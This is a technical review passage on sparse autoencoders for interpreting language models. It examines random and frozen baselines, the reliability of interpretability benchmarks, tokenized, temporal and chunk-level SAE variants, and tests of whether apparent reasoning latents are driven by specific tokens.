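Researchers use probing to test whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. They pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a classifier on its activations. Random guessing would score 0.5. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance, which may explain part of the baselines' success.

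Causal editing uses a test called RAVEL. Researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and let the model continue. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE and had GPT-4o-mini write and test the explanations. The test had 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best-scoring latents in the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs had abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities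 in people.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their headline figures come from different baselines. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on causal editing, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which reaches only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder in the table also reflects some information about the data, because its random vectors have the same covariance as real activations. Drawing the directions uniformly instead lowers its explained variance to 0.430.

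The statistical tests also show a larger difference than the word "match" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a fully trained SAE and a frozen one, across three layers in two language models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the two are equal.

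Many of the causal editing results where baselines score close to fully trained SAEs are uninformative. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the intended one. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAEs score 0.51 and the baselines score between 0.49 and 0.51, so editing barely works with any of them. At layer 12, where editing does work, the frozen decoder scores 0.554, which is only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the fully trained SAE's score.

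### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to a fully trained SAE overall. Korznikov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SAEs can do well with nearly random directions. They calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has less than a 1 in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within the permitted range of any decoder vector.

That calculation concerns an exact match, and a vector can learn a lot without one. Let $w_0$ be a decoder vector's starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector can move to

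$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u, \qquad w \cdot w_0 = 0.8, \qquad w \cdot u = 0.6$$

If a vector starts orthogonal to a direction $u$ and moves toward it until its cosine similarity with its start falls to 0.8, its similarity with $u$ rises to 0.6, and $u$ could be a feature of the language model. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a feature would reach only about 0.09. If that closest vector moved as far toward the feature as it could while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its start, its similarity with the feature would rise to about 0.67.

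Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table combines those results with those for a frozen decoder. Both the frozen and soft-frozen decoders started from uniformly random directions.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest turn | Possible similarity to a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
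| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | any | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting each decoder vector turn by at most 18 degrees closes 62 percent of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and the fully trained one, and 75 percent of the gap in causal editing. These gains suggest that the decoder learns a good deal within the limit, since such a small movement should have made little difference if nearly random directions were enough. Probing scores, however, are slightly lower with limited movement than with none.

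The soft-frozen decoder is still a problem for the view that decoder vectors are the model's features. In their test with known features, Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as found only if a decoder vector's similarity to it exceeded 0.8. A soft-frozen vector could reach that level only if its initial similarity was at least 0.28, which is practically impossible by chance in 2,304 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can therefore get high scores without recovering features by this standard, although its decoder vectors have learned something about them.

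Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after observing a JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5 percent of the training steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, and its final value was 0.86, but most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. They measured direction only during the first tenth of training, so the measurements do not show where the vectors ended up. They present their account of how such SAEs work as a hypothesis, and their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs.

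### An audit of the benchmarks

A frozen decoder also reveals little about interpretability scores, because these scores don't depend directly on the decoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder vectors among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each latent still fired on the same inputs but now added a direction belonging to a different latent. Chanin also built an SAE with random weights and set its activation threshold to roughly match the original's L0.

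| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Probing (five latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined the SAE's reconstructions, but its interpretability and probing scores did not change, because both use only the latents' activations. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and the interpretability score measures only the result of that learning. The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline, and its interpretability scores were clearly lower.

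Chanin's SAE with random weights also scored about 0.1 lower, so automated interpretability can detect a random encoder on a trained model. The random SAE's score of 0.694 does not mean that most of its latents are interpretable, because correctly predicting that a latent will be inactive also raises the score.

Random variation makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, two single scores must differ by more than

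$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before one can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the SAEs differ. For automated interpretability with 1,000 latents, $s$ was 0.004 and the threshold 0.016. With only 200 latents, in a separate set of runs, $s$ was 0.010, which gives a threshold of about 0.04.

Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents, and their interpretability scores come from single runs. Chanin's threshold is only a rough guide here because their scoring procedure was different, but it suggests that the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is too small to show a difference in either direction. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, so their comparisons could also miss differences of a few hundredths.

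In another experiment, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three runs of each, and tested whether the benchmarks could distinguish them. Only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that stood out clearly from random variation, and automated interpretability was not among the 7.

A benchmark that detects a shuffled decoder can still be unreliable. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting profession. Its score fell to about zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder, as it should. But on artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Distinguishing trained SAEs from random or damaged ones is therefore only a minimum requirement for a benchmark.

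### Scoring without written explanations

A poor score can reflect a poor explanation instead of an uninterpretable latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the explanation. In their main method, intruder detection, a language model gets five short texts. Four activate the latent and have the activating tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it and has random tokens marked. The score is how often the language model picks out the intruder, and guessing gives 20 percent.

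Human judges found the intruder 64 percent of the time across 105 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose also tested a method that needs less compute. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, to check whether activating texts are more similar to each other than to other texts.

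Neither method is likely to separate trained from random transformers. For a latent that fires on " file", four texts would have that word marked and the fifth a different word, so the intruder would be obvious. The random models' token latents could even score higher than before. For example, the "Stark" latent was explained as being about people with authority, and that mistake would no longer lower its score.

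Paulo and Belrose compared their methods with fuzzing, but did not test random transformers. Fuzzing scores correlated at 0.78 with the language model's intruder scores and at 0.87 with the embedding scores. All three methods use texts with marked tokens and give higher scores to latents with a consistent trigger, whether a word or an idea. So an easily recognized trigger matters more than the easily written explanation in Riggs's account.

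### What a score would need

A comparison between trained and random models could first match latents by token entropy. Researchers would divide the latents into bands of similar entropy and compare scores within each band. If $p_h$ is the share of the trained model's latents in band $h$, the matched difference is

$$\Delta = \sum_h p_h \left( \bar{S}_h^{\text{trained}} - \bar{S}_h^{\text{random}} \right)$$

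In the invented example with averages of 0.86 and 0.87, suppose the token latents form one band and all other latents a second. The two models score the same in the token band, and the trained model scores 0.25 higher in the other. The matched difference is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ in favor of the trained model, although its overall average is slightly lower.

The data from Heap and colleagues also support this, because only the trained Pythia-6.9B had latents with both high entropy and high scores. But a sample of 100 latents per SAE may include very few high-entropy latents from a random model, so researchers would need to sample each entropy band separately to compare the models reliably.

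Some latents fire on a single token, but only in certain contexts. Matching by entropy would still group these with simple token latents. The scoring test could tell them apart by using non-activating examples that contain the same token. For a " file" latent that fires only in legal text, the explanation "the word 'file'" would then do no better than chance, while an explanation that mentioned the legal context could score well. A latent that fires on every " file" would have no such non-activating examples, which would identify it as a token latent.

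Both changes would improve the measurement of what triggers a latent, but neither tests whether the model computes anything with it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measure something closer to computation. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, then ask how strongly each output latent responds to a small change in each input latent. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the activations of the input and output latents, these responses form a matrix called the Jacobian:

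$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

Both SAEs allow $k$ active latents per token, so at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero, or 1,024 for $k = 32$. The training loss adds a penalty on the size of these entries to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The penalty favors pairs of dictionaries in which each output latent depends on only a few input latents. In Pythia models, Farnik and colleagues obtained much sparser Jacobians from trained transformers than from random ones. Latents trained with the penalty had about the same fuzzing scores as those of ordinary SAEs, so the Jacobian's sparsity reflects a property that the interpretability score does not measure.

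The paper calls the finding preliminary, and the method covers one MLP layer at a time. Weight magnitude could also affect the result, because larger weights tend to produce larger Jacobian entries. The fairest comparison would be a random model whose weights match the trained model's in magnitude, like the re-randomized versions of Pythia.

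## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is designed to spend less on single tokens?

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and get high interpretability scores even if many of its latents only track tokens. Researchers who want more latents that track context therefore have to change how the SAE reconstructs activations or what it reconstructs. In the tokenized SAE of Dooms and Wilhelm, a table supplies a vector for each token, so the latents no longer have to represent the token itself. Later methods reward latents for staying active across neighboring tokens, or train the SAE on averages over whole passages. The recent method VASAE instead ties latents to tokens on purpose.

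### How a tokenized SAE works

A tokenized SAE is an ordinary SAE with a lookup table that holds one learned vector $T_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. At position $t$, where the token is $w_t$, it computes

$$z_t = f\left(W^{\text{enc}}(x_t - b^{\text{dec}}) + b^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x}_t = b^{\text{dec}} + T_{w_t} + \sum_j z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

The encoder in the first line is the same as in many ordinary SAEs. It takes the whole activation as input, including the part that comes from the token. It does not use the table, so researchers can compute which latents are active without looking up the token. They need the table only for the reconstruction in the second line, where $T_{w_t}$ acts as a bias that differs from token to token.

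Suppose the word " file" contributes $5u$ to the activation and legal text contributes $3c$, where $u$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. In a court report, the activation at " file" is $5u + 3c$. The dictionary has one latent for each direction, but only one latent can be active at a time.

| SAE | Supplied by the table | Left for the latents | Best latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
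| Ordinary | nothing | $5u + 3c$ | token latent | 9 |
| Tokenized | $5u$ | $3c$ | context latent | 0 |

In the ordinary SAE, the context latent would leave an error of 25, so the token latent is the better choice. In the tokenized SAE, the token latent would add a second copy of $5u$ and make the reconstruction worse. An ordinary SAE with two active latents could also reach an error of zero, so in this example the table saves one active latent.

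Real activations do not divide so neatly. For a given set of latents, the best table vector is the average of what they leave over at that token:

$$T_v^* = \mathbb{E}\left[x_t - b^{\text{dec}} - \sum_j z_{t,j}\, d_j \;\middle|\; w_t = v\right]$$

A word like " plaintiff" occurs almost only in legal text, so its table vector could include most of $c$. A latent for legal text would then have little left to reconstruct at that word. The table can therefore include context as well as token identity when a token reliably predicts its context.

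### Training the table

Dooms and Wilhelm start each table vector at the activation the token produces without context, with only the start marker before it. They also start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so that the latents roughly reproduce the input from the beginning. At full strength, the two together would reconstruct the token twice. A balance parameter $\alpha$ prevents this:

$$T_v = \alpha\, x(b, v), \qquad W^{\text{enc}} = (1 - \alpha)\,(W^{\text{dec}})^{\mathsf T}$$

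Here $x(b, v)$ is the activation at token $v$ when only the marker $b$ precedes it. Every value of $\alpha$ tested gave better results than an ordinary SAE, and 0.5 worked well throughout.

They also estimated how much of its original vector each table entry keeps during training. The estimate settled near 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and 0.5 in the later ones. The corresponding values for Pythia-1.4B were about 0.45 and 0.4. A decline with depth makes sense if context matters more in later layers. The values suggest that the latents still reconstruct a good part of what a lone token produces, so the separation is less complete than in the example.

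The table needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE because each of its vectors changes only when its token occurs. In theory, multiplying the general rate by L0, the number of active latents, should compensate for this. With 30 active latents and a general rate of 0.0001, that would give 0.003, but Dooms and Wilhelm got good results with 0.01.

The table adds only 3 to 5 percent to training time but uses a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small, it holds 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 38.6 million in total. Dooms and Wilhelm say that this doubles the memory of an SAE of common size, which is right for one with 24,576 latents. Their own SAEs have 12,288 latents and 18.9 million encoder and decoder weights, so the table makes them about three times as large. They suggest that a shorter table, covering only the most common tokens, could reduce the memory use.

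### Reconstruction and training speed

For their main comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm trained tokenized and ordinary SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 300 million tokens and varying how many latents could be active. They measured the reconstruction error and the added cross-entropy, which is the fractional increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

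Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active latents. If an ordinary SAE used 40 latents per token, a tokenized one would need about 30. The table contributes only one vector per token, so the reduction of ten suggests that ordinary SAEs often use several latents to reconstruct what that vector supplies.

The table in the tokenized SAE with a ReLU encoder was mistakenly never updated in this comparison, so the results probably understate how well the method can work with that encoder.

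Dooms and Wilhelm then trained TopK SAEs with 30 active latents on layers 5 to 11. The table improved reconstruction in every layer, with no visible decline in the deeper ones. The tokenized SAEs also reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster, which would mean training on about 25 to 42 million tokens instead of about 250 million.

The largest model they tested was Pythia-1.4B, using TopK SAEs with 50 active latents. The table shows the added cross-entropy, where lower is better.

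| Layer | Ordinary TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens, which they acknowledge is too few. Stopping early favors the method that learns faster, so the final difference could be smaller, but they saw no sign that the ordinary SAEs were catching up. The relative benefit shrinks with depth here, unlike in GPT-2 small.

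### Fewer latents respond to lone tokens

When Dooms and Wilhelm repeated their lone-token test on the tokenized SAEs for layer 8, fewer than 5 percent of latents responded strongly to any token, compared with 76 percent in Bloom's SAE for the same layer. This difference is evidence that the latents had changed, which better reconstruction alone would not show.

Part of this drop follows from the design. The table starts out with the same activations that the test uses as input, so a latent has less to add when a token appears alone. The latent could still respond to that token in running text. The test also counts only activations above 5, and tokenized SAEs with $\alpha = 0.5$ start with an encoder at half strength, which may make that threshold harder to reach.

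In a second comparison, which does not depend on activation strength, Dooms and Wilhelm measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and the activations of all lone tokens. The highest similarities were much lower in a tokenized SAE than in an ordinary TopK SAE with the same training.

They also repeated their n-gram test, which starts from real text, on latents with a peak activation above 10. The tokenized SAE had fewer latents that came close to their peak on the last token alone, and more that needed three or more tokens. This is better evidence that the dictionary changed, although it relies on one text per latent. A latent that needs three tokens is not necessarily abstract, and many latents in tokenized SAEs still track short phrases.

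Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs for layer 8 without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They scored consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions) and complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning).

| SAE | Mean consistency | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAE | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU, tokenized | 3.4 | 2.9 |
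| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK, tokenized | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Complexity rises by 1.8 points for ReLU and 1.3 for TopK. Both differences would be more than two standard errors even if the individual ratings were as scattered as these averages allow. The increase in consistency for TopK could easily be due to chance. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary, and there was only one SAE of each kind. Bloom's SAE also got 2.5 for complexity without a table, so other details of training may matter about as much.

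### Is the gain only a larger dictionary?

A table with 50,257 vectors adds many more directions for reconstruction. In an online discussion of the method, a reader asked whether an ordinary SAE with a much larger dictionary would do just as well. The authors replied that a tokenized SAE with an expansion factor of 8 had lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE with a factor of 64, with 30 active latents in both.

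| | Tokenized, factor 8 | Ordinary, factor 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6,144 | 49,152 |
| Table vectors | 50,257 | 0 |
| Total directions | 56,401 | 49,152 |
| Weights in encoder, decoder and table | 48 million | 75 million |

The two SAEs have similar numbers of directions, and the tokenized SAE has far fewer weights because table vectors need no encoder. A bug also put the tokenized SAE at a disadvantage by keeping its table at the initial values. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gain. But both SAEs trained on only 130 million tokens, and the larger one was improving slightly faster at the end, so longer training might have changed the result.

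The authors also found that about a quarter of the latents in an ordinary SAE with a factor of 64 had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.9 with a table vector. These roughly 12,000 latents partly duplicate what the table would supply. However, a table vector is less flexible than a latent because it always has the same strength and applies to exactly one token.

### Directions that tokens share

Another objection concerns how to interpret the table. Suppose that the vectors for " 7", " 8" and " 9" all point in nearly the same direction. A researcher who saw a later part of the model respond to the table vector for " 9" might conclude that it detects that digit, when it actually detects numbers in general. One can write each table vector as a shared part and a specific part:

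$$T_v = s_{g(v)} + r_v$$

Here $g(v)$ is the group that token $v$ belongs to, such as numbers. The table stores only the sum, so its labels do not show which part the model uses.

The authors replied that similar vectors cause the same problem in any decoder, and the reader who had raised the point agreed. They also expected the problem to be milder in the table, because each vector applies to exactly one token, so training favors representing that token precisely. They gave no measurement of how similar the table vectors are.

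The objection matters because shared directions can result from learning. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent for plural nouns in the embedding table of Pythia-70M, a grouping that the model could only have learned in training. A tokenized SAE may move such groupings out of the dictionary and into its lookup table, so a token's vector in that table may include structure that the model learned. Researchers could train a second SAE on the table's vectors to find these groupings again.

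### Temporal SAEs and neighboring tokens

A latent for " file" is usually inactive at the next word, while a latent for legal text could stay active for a whole paragraph. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train context latents without labeled data. The method reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for "high-level" latents. These must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the full dictionary must reconstruct it too, so the other 80 percent learns to supply what the high-level latents miss.

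An additional loss applies only to the high-level latents. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighboring tokens from different texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations at the second token of pair $i$ and those at the first token of pair $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

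The loss is low when a token resembles its own neighbor more than it resembles tokens from other texts. With two pairs, if a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbor and 0.1 to the token from the other text, its term in the first sum is 0.37. If both similarities were 0.5, the term would be 0.69. A latent that fires on every token would not lower the loss, because it would raise all the similarities.

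Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents, 20 of them active per token, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared Temporal SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20-to-80 split but no temporal loss. They measured smoothness by each active latent's largest change between neighboring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own activation.

| SAE | Explained variance | Jump, all latents | Jump, first 20% | Jump, other 80% | Interpretability score |
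|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The loss puts steadier latents in the high-level part of the dictionary and more changeable ones in the rest, but the dictionary as a whole is no smoother than the BatchTopK SAE's. The interpretability score is the same for all three SAEs, so it does not reflect this difference.

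The sorting makes some information easier to read. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, small sets of latents from the Temporal SAE predicted a question's subject, and which question a token came from, considerably better than latents from the other SAEs, and predicted parts of speech about equally well. In Pythia-160M, replacing the loss with a simpler one that only penalized differences between neighboring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for subject and 10 for the source question, so the comparison with tokens from other texts is an important part of the method.

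Giving the high-level latents half of the dictionary raised accuracy on the source question by 9 points but lowered it on parts of speech by 8. Comparing a token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbor had a similar effect. Researchers can thus favor context or grammar, but improving accuracy on one tends to lower it on the other.

Matryoshka and Temporal latents also affect the model's text differently. Bhalla and colleagues increased the activation of 30 latents in Gemma-2-2B as it generated text. Strong increases in Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat characters or words. With Temporal latents, the text stayed coherent over a wider range of strengths and moved toward the intended topic, such as medical case reports. A language model made most of these judgments, with some manual checks.

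Temporal SAEs change what one part of the dictionary learns, but they do not remove token latents. Bhalla and colleagues used a set of human ratings of chatbot answers to list the 15 latents whose average activation differed most between rejected and preferred answers, and one of these was explained as "the word the". They also trained a Temporal SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, but only for a fifth of the usual training steps, and they assessed it only by plotting its activations.

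### Averaging over a passage

The chunk-level SAEs of Wang and colleagues read the average activation of a whole passage, or chunk, of 32 to 512 tokens. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a token's own vector $e(w_t)$ and a context vector $c$ that stays the same throughout a chunk of $L$ tokens. The average is then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} e(w_t) + c$$

A word that occurs once in 128 tokens contributes only 1/128 of its vector, while the context vector keeps its full length. A latent for a single word would therefore reduce the error much less than in an ordinary SAE.

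Wang and colleagues trained three versions. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk, which comes from the same document but which the model processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both, using half of its latents for the prediction. All three read layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B and use the same training text, dictionary size and average number of active latents as the BatchTopK SAE in which only 17.2 percent of sampled latents represented high-level concepts.

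In Mean-Chunk that share was 34.8 percent (348 of 1,000 latents). For Temporal SAEs it was 16.8 percent, no better than for BatchTopK. This does not necessarily contradict Bhalla and colleagues' results. Their classifiers used the most informative latents or all of them together, whereas Wang and colleagues drew latents at random, and only a fifth of a Temporal SAE's latents are meant to be high-level. Wang and colleagues' version also weighted differences in similarity ten times as strongly in the loss as the original did.

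The contrast is largest in a test on reasoning. Wang and colleagues chose one latent from each SAE for backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). A language model then rewrote 100 test passages so that they still described backtracking but without typical words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, while the BatchTopK and Temporal latents detected fewer than 5 percent.

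The low figures are good evidence that the latents chosen from the token-level SAEs depended on particular words. The size of the gap is less informative, because the rewriting instructions targeted words that had activated those latents, not words that might activate Mean-Chunk's latents. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages across the study's five kinds of reasoning.

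Cross-Chunk did best at finding related passages. The task was to match one chunk of a document with another from the same document, chosen from 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. The right chunk was in the top five 77.0 percent of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64.1 percent with the Temporal SAE. This advantage is unsurprising because the task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training, which is to predict one part of a document from another.

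Wang and colleagues also scored written explanations of latents, and those for chunk-level latents scored higher. But they told the explainer to describe the whole passage and not to look for a trigger token, which puts any latent that has one at a disadvantage.

Chunk-level SAEs learn different latents partly because they have a different task. They describe what a passage contains, not what the model represents at a particular word, and an average cannot show which position the information came from. Averaging also does not remove the influence of input statistics. Even in a transformer with random weights, the average for a legal text would differ from the average for a recipe because the two contain different words. All of Wang and colleagues' comparisons use the same trained model, so they do not show how many high-level latents reflect typical vocabulary and how many reflect something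 the model computes.

### VASAE ties latents to tokens

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, treat the link to tokens as a convenience. They want each latent to come with a name, so that researchers have a starting point before they inspect it. For every decoder vector $d_i$, their method finds the token embedding $e_v$ with the highest cosine similarity, and training then rewards a high value:

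$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, e_v), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

The nearest token becomes the latent's name. It can change during training, and the decoder vectors can still move to improve the reconstruction.

Zhang and colleagues used as many latents as tokens in the vocabulary, with at most 32 active at a time. In GPT-2 small, between 89 and 94 percent of decoder vectors in layers 0 to 10 had a similarity of at least 0.8 to a token embedding, as did 68.5 percent in layer 11. No decoder vectors in an ordinary SAE reached that threshold. Average explained variance was 0.965 for both.

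With a stronger reward in Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8 percent of the vectors in layer 0 reached 0.8. The share was lower in layer 15, and alignment was unstable in the last layer. Many of the 119,016 aligned latents in layer 0 share a name, so there are only 77,371 different names, which cover about 60 percent of the vocabulary.

These percentages depend only on decoder vectors and count every latent equally, including any that never fire, so they do not mean that 90 percent of the latents fire on their token. The reconstruction loss does not affect the decoder vector of a latent that never fires, so the reward could pull that vector onto an embedding without making reconstruction worse.

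The figures for the ordinary SAE suggest that this could matter. For most of its decoder vectors, the closest embedding had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 50,257 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15, so many of the vectors may have been no closer to a token embedding than chance would produce. This would be expected if many latents were rarely or never active. In the published examples, some aligned latents do fire on related words. For example, a latent named "located" fires in a sentence about a café's address. But these examples do not show how much of the reconstruction comes from aligned latents.

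Zhang and colleagues also tested an SAE whose decoder vectors were exactly the token embeddings. It did very badly, with an average explained variance of −0.434 in GPT-2 small. They conclude that the dictionary must be free to move away from the embeddings. However, the formula they give for this SAE has no decoder bias. A bias alone could supply the average activation and reach an explained variance of 0, so the result is weak evidence of how well token embeddings would work with a bias.

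VASAE changes the directions in the dictionary rather than only labeling the latents of a finished SAE. It is unclear whether this changes which patterns the latents detect, because Zhang and colleagues examined only a few examples. They stress that a token name does not explain a latent, and that showing what a latent does requires evidence from its activations, its connections to other parts of the model, or interventions.

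### Lookup terms in larger models

Pythia-1.4B still appears to be the largest model with published results for a lookup table. The lookup-table project's summary proposes extending the method with a table for n-grams and a table that uses latents from an earlier layer's SAE. A complete bigram table would need billions of vectors, so a practical one would have to cover only common bigrams.

Memory is a bigger problem in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so a full table would hold about 525 million numbers per layer, nearly twice as many as the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 32,768 latents.

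Temporal SAEs, chunk-level SAEs and VASAE have not had to compete with a tokenized SAE, since their authors compared them with other baselines. A simpler measurement could also help to separate the effects of the token from those of context. If the table holds only the average activation for each token and there are no latents, it explains the fraction

$$R_{\text{token}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_t - \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid w_t] \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_t - \mathbb{E}[x_t] \rVert_2^2}$$

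of the variance. Researchers could compute this for each layer of a trained transformer and of a random one, then count only the variance beyond it as evidence that an SAE has captured context.

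## Which latents survive tests for token triggers?

A researcher who wants to use a latent, for instance to detect when a model is reasoning, needs to know whether it depends on more than a few words. George Ma and colleagues ran the hardest test of this so far in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They collected latents that seemed to detect reasoning and tried to activate them by adding a few words to unrelated text. For the latents that did not respond, a language model then searched for counterexamples to the claim that they detect reasoning. None of the latents met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Latents of other kinds have passed tests for token triggers, but most of those tests were easier.

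### Choosing candidates by contrast

Ma and colleagues chose candidate reasoning latents the way earlier studies often had, by keeping those that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. The reasoning text came from s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions on many subjects with the reasoning written out. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut each one to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text.

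They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For two equally large sets of texts, it is

$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $s_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's highest activations in the reasoning texts, and $\bar a_2$ and $s_2$ are those in the other texts. The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

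These candidates are not very good detectors of reasoning. For one layer of Gemma-3-4B, Ma and colleagues also ranked latents by AUROC, and the top 100 averaged only 0.67, which means that a reasoning text activated such a latent more strongly than a non-reasoning text did only about two times in three. The candidates also depended on the dataset. A latent for reasoning in general should appear in the top 100 for both s1K and General Inquiry, but in the two Gemma-3 models those lists shared only 11 to 32 latents.

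### Adding a few tokens to unrelated text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, bigrams and trigrams with the highest average activation in the reasoning text, then inserted some of them into 500 texts from the Pile. They tried eight versions of this test. In some, they put three tokens at the start of the text, spread them through it, or used them to replace random words. In others, they inserted two bigrams, one trigram, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They classified each latent by the version with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d.

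| Category | Cohen's d | Chance that a text with added tokens has the higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | below 56% |

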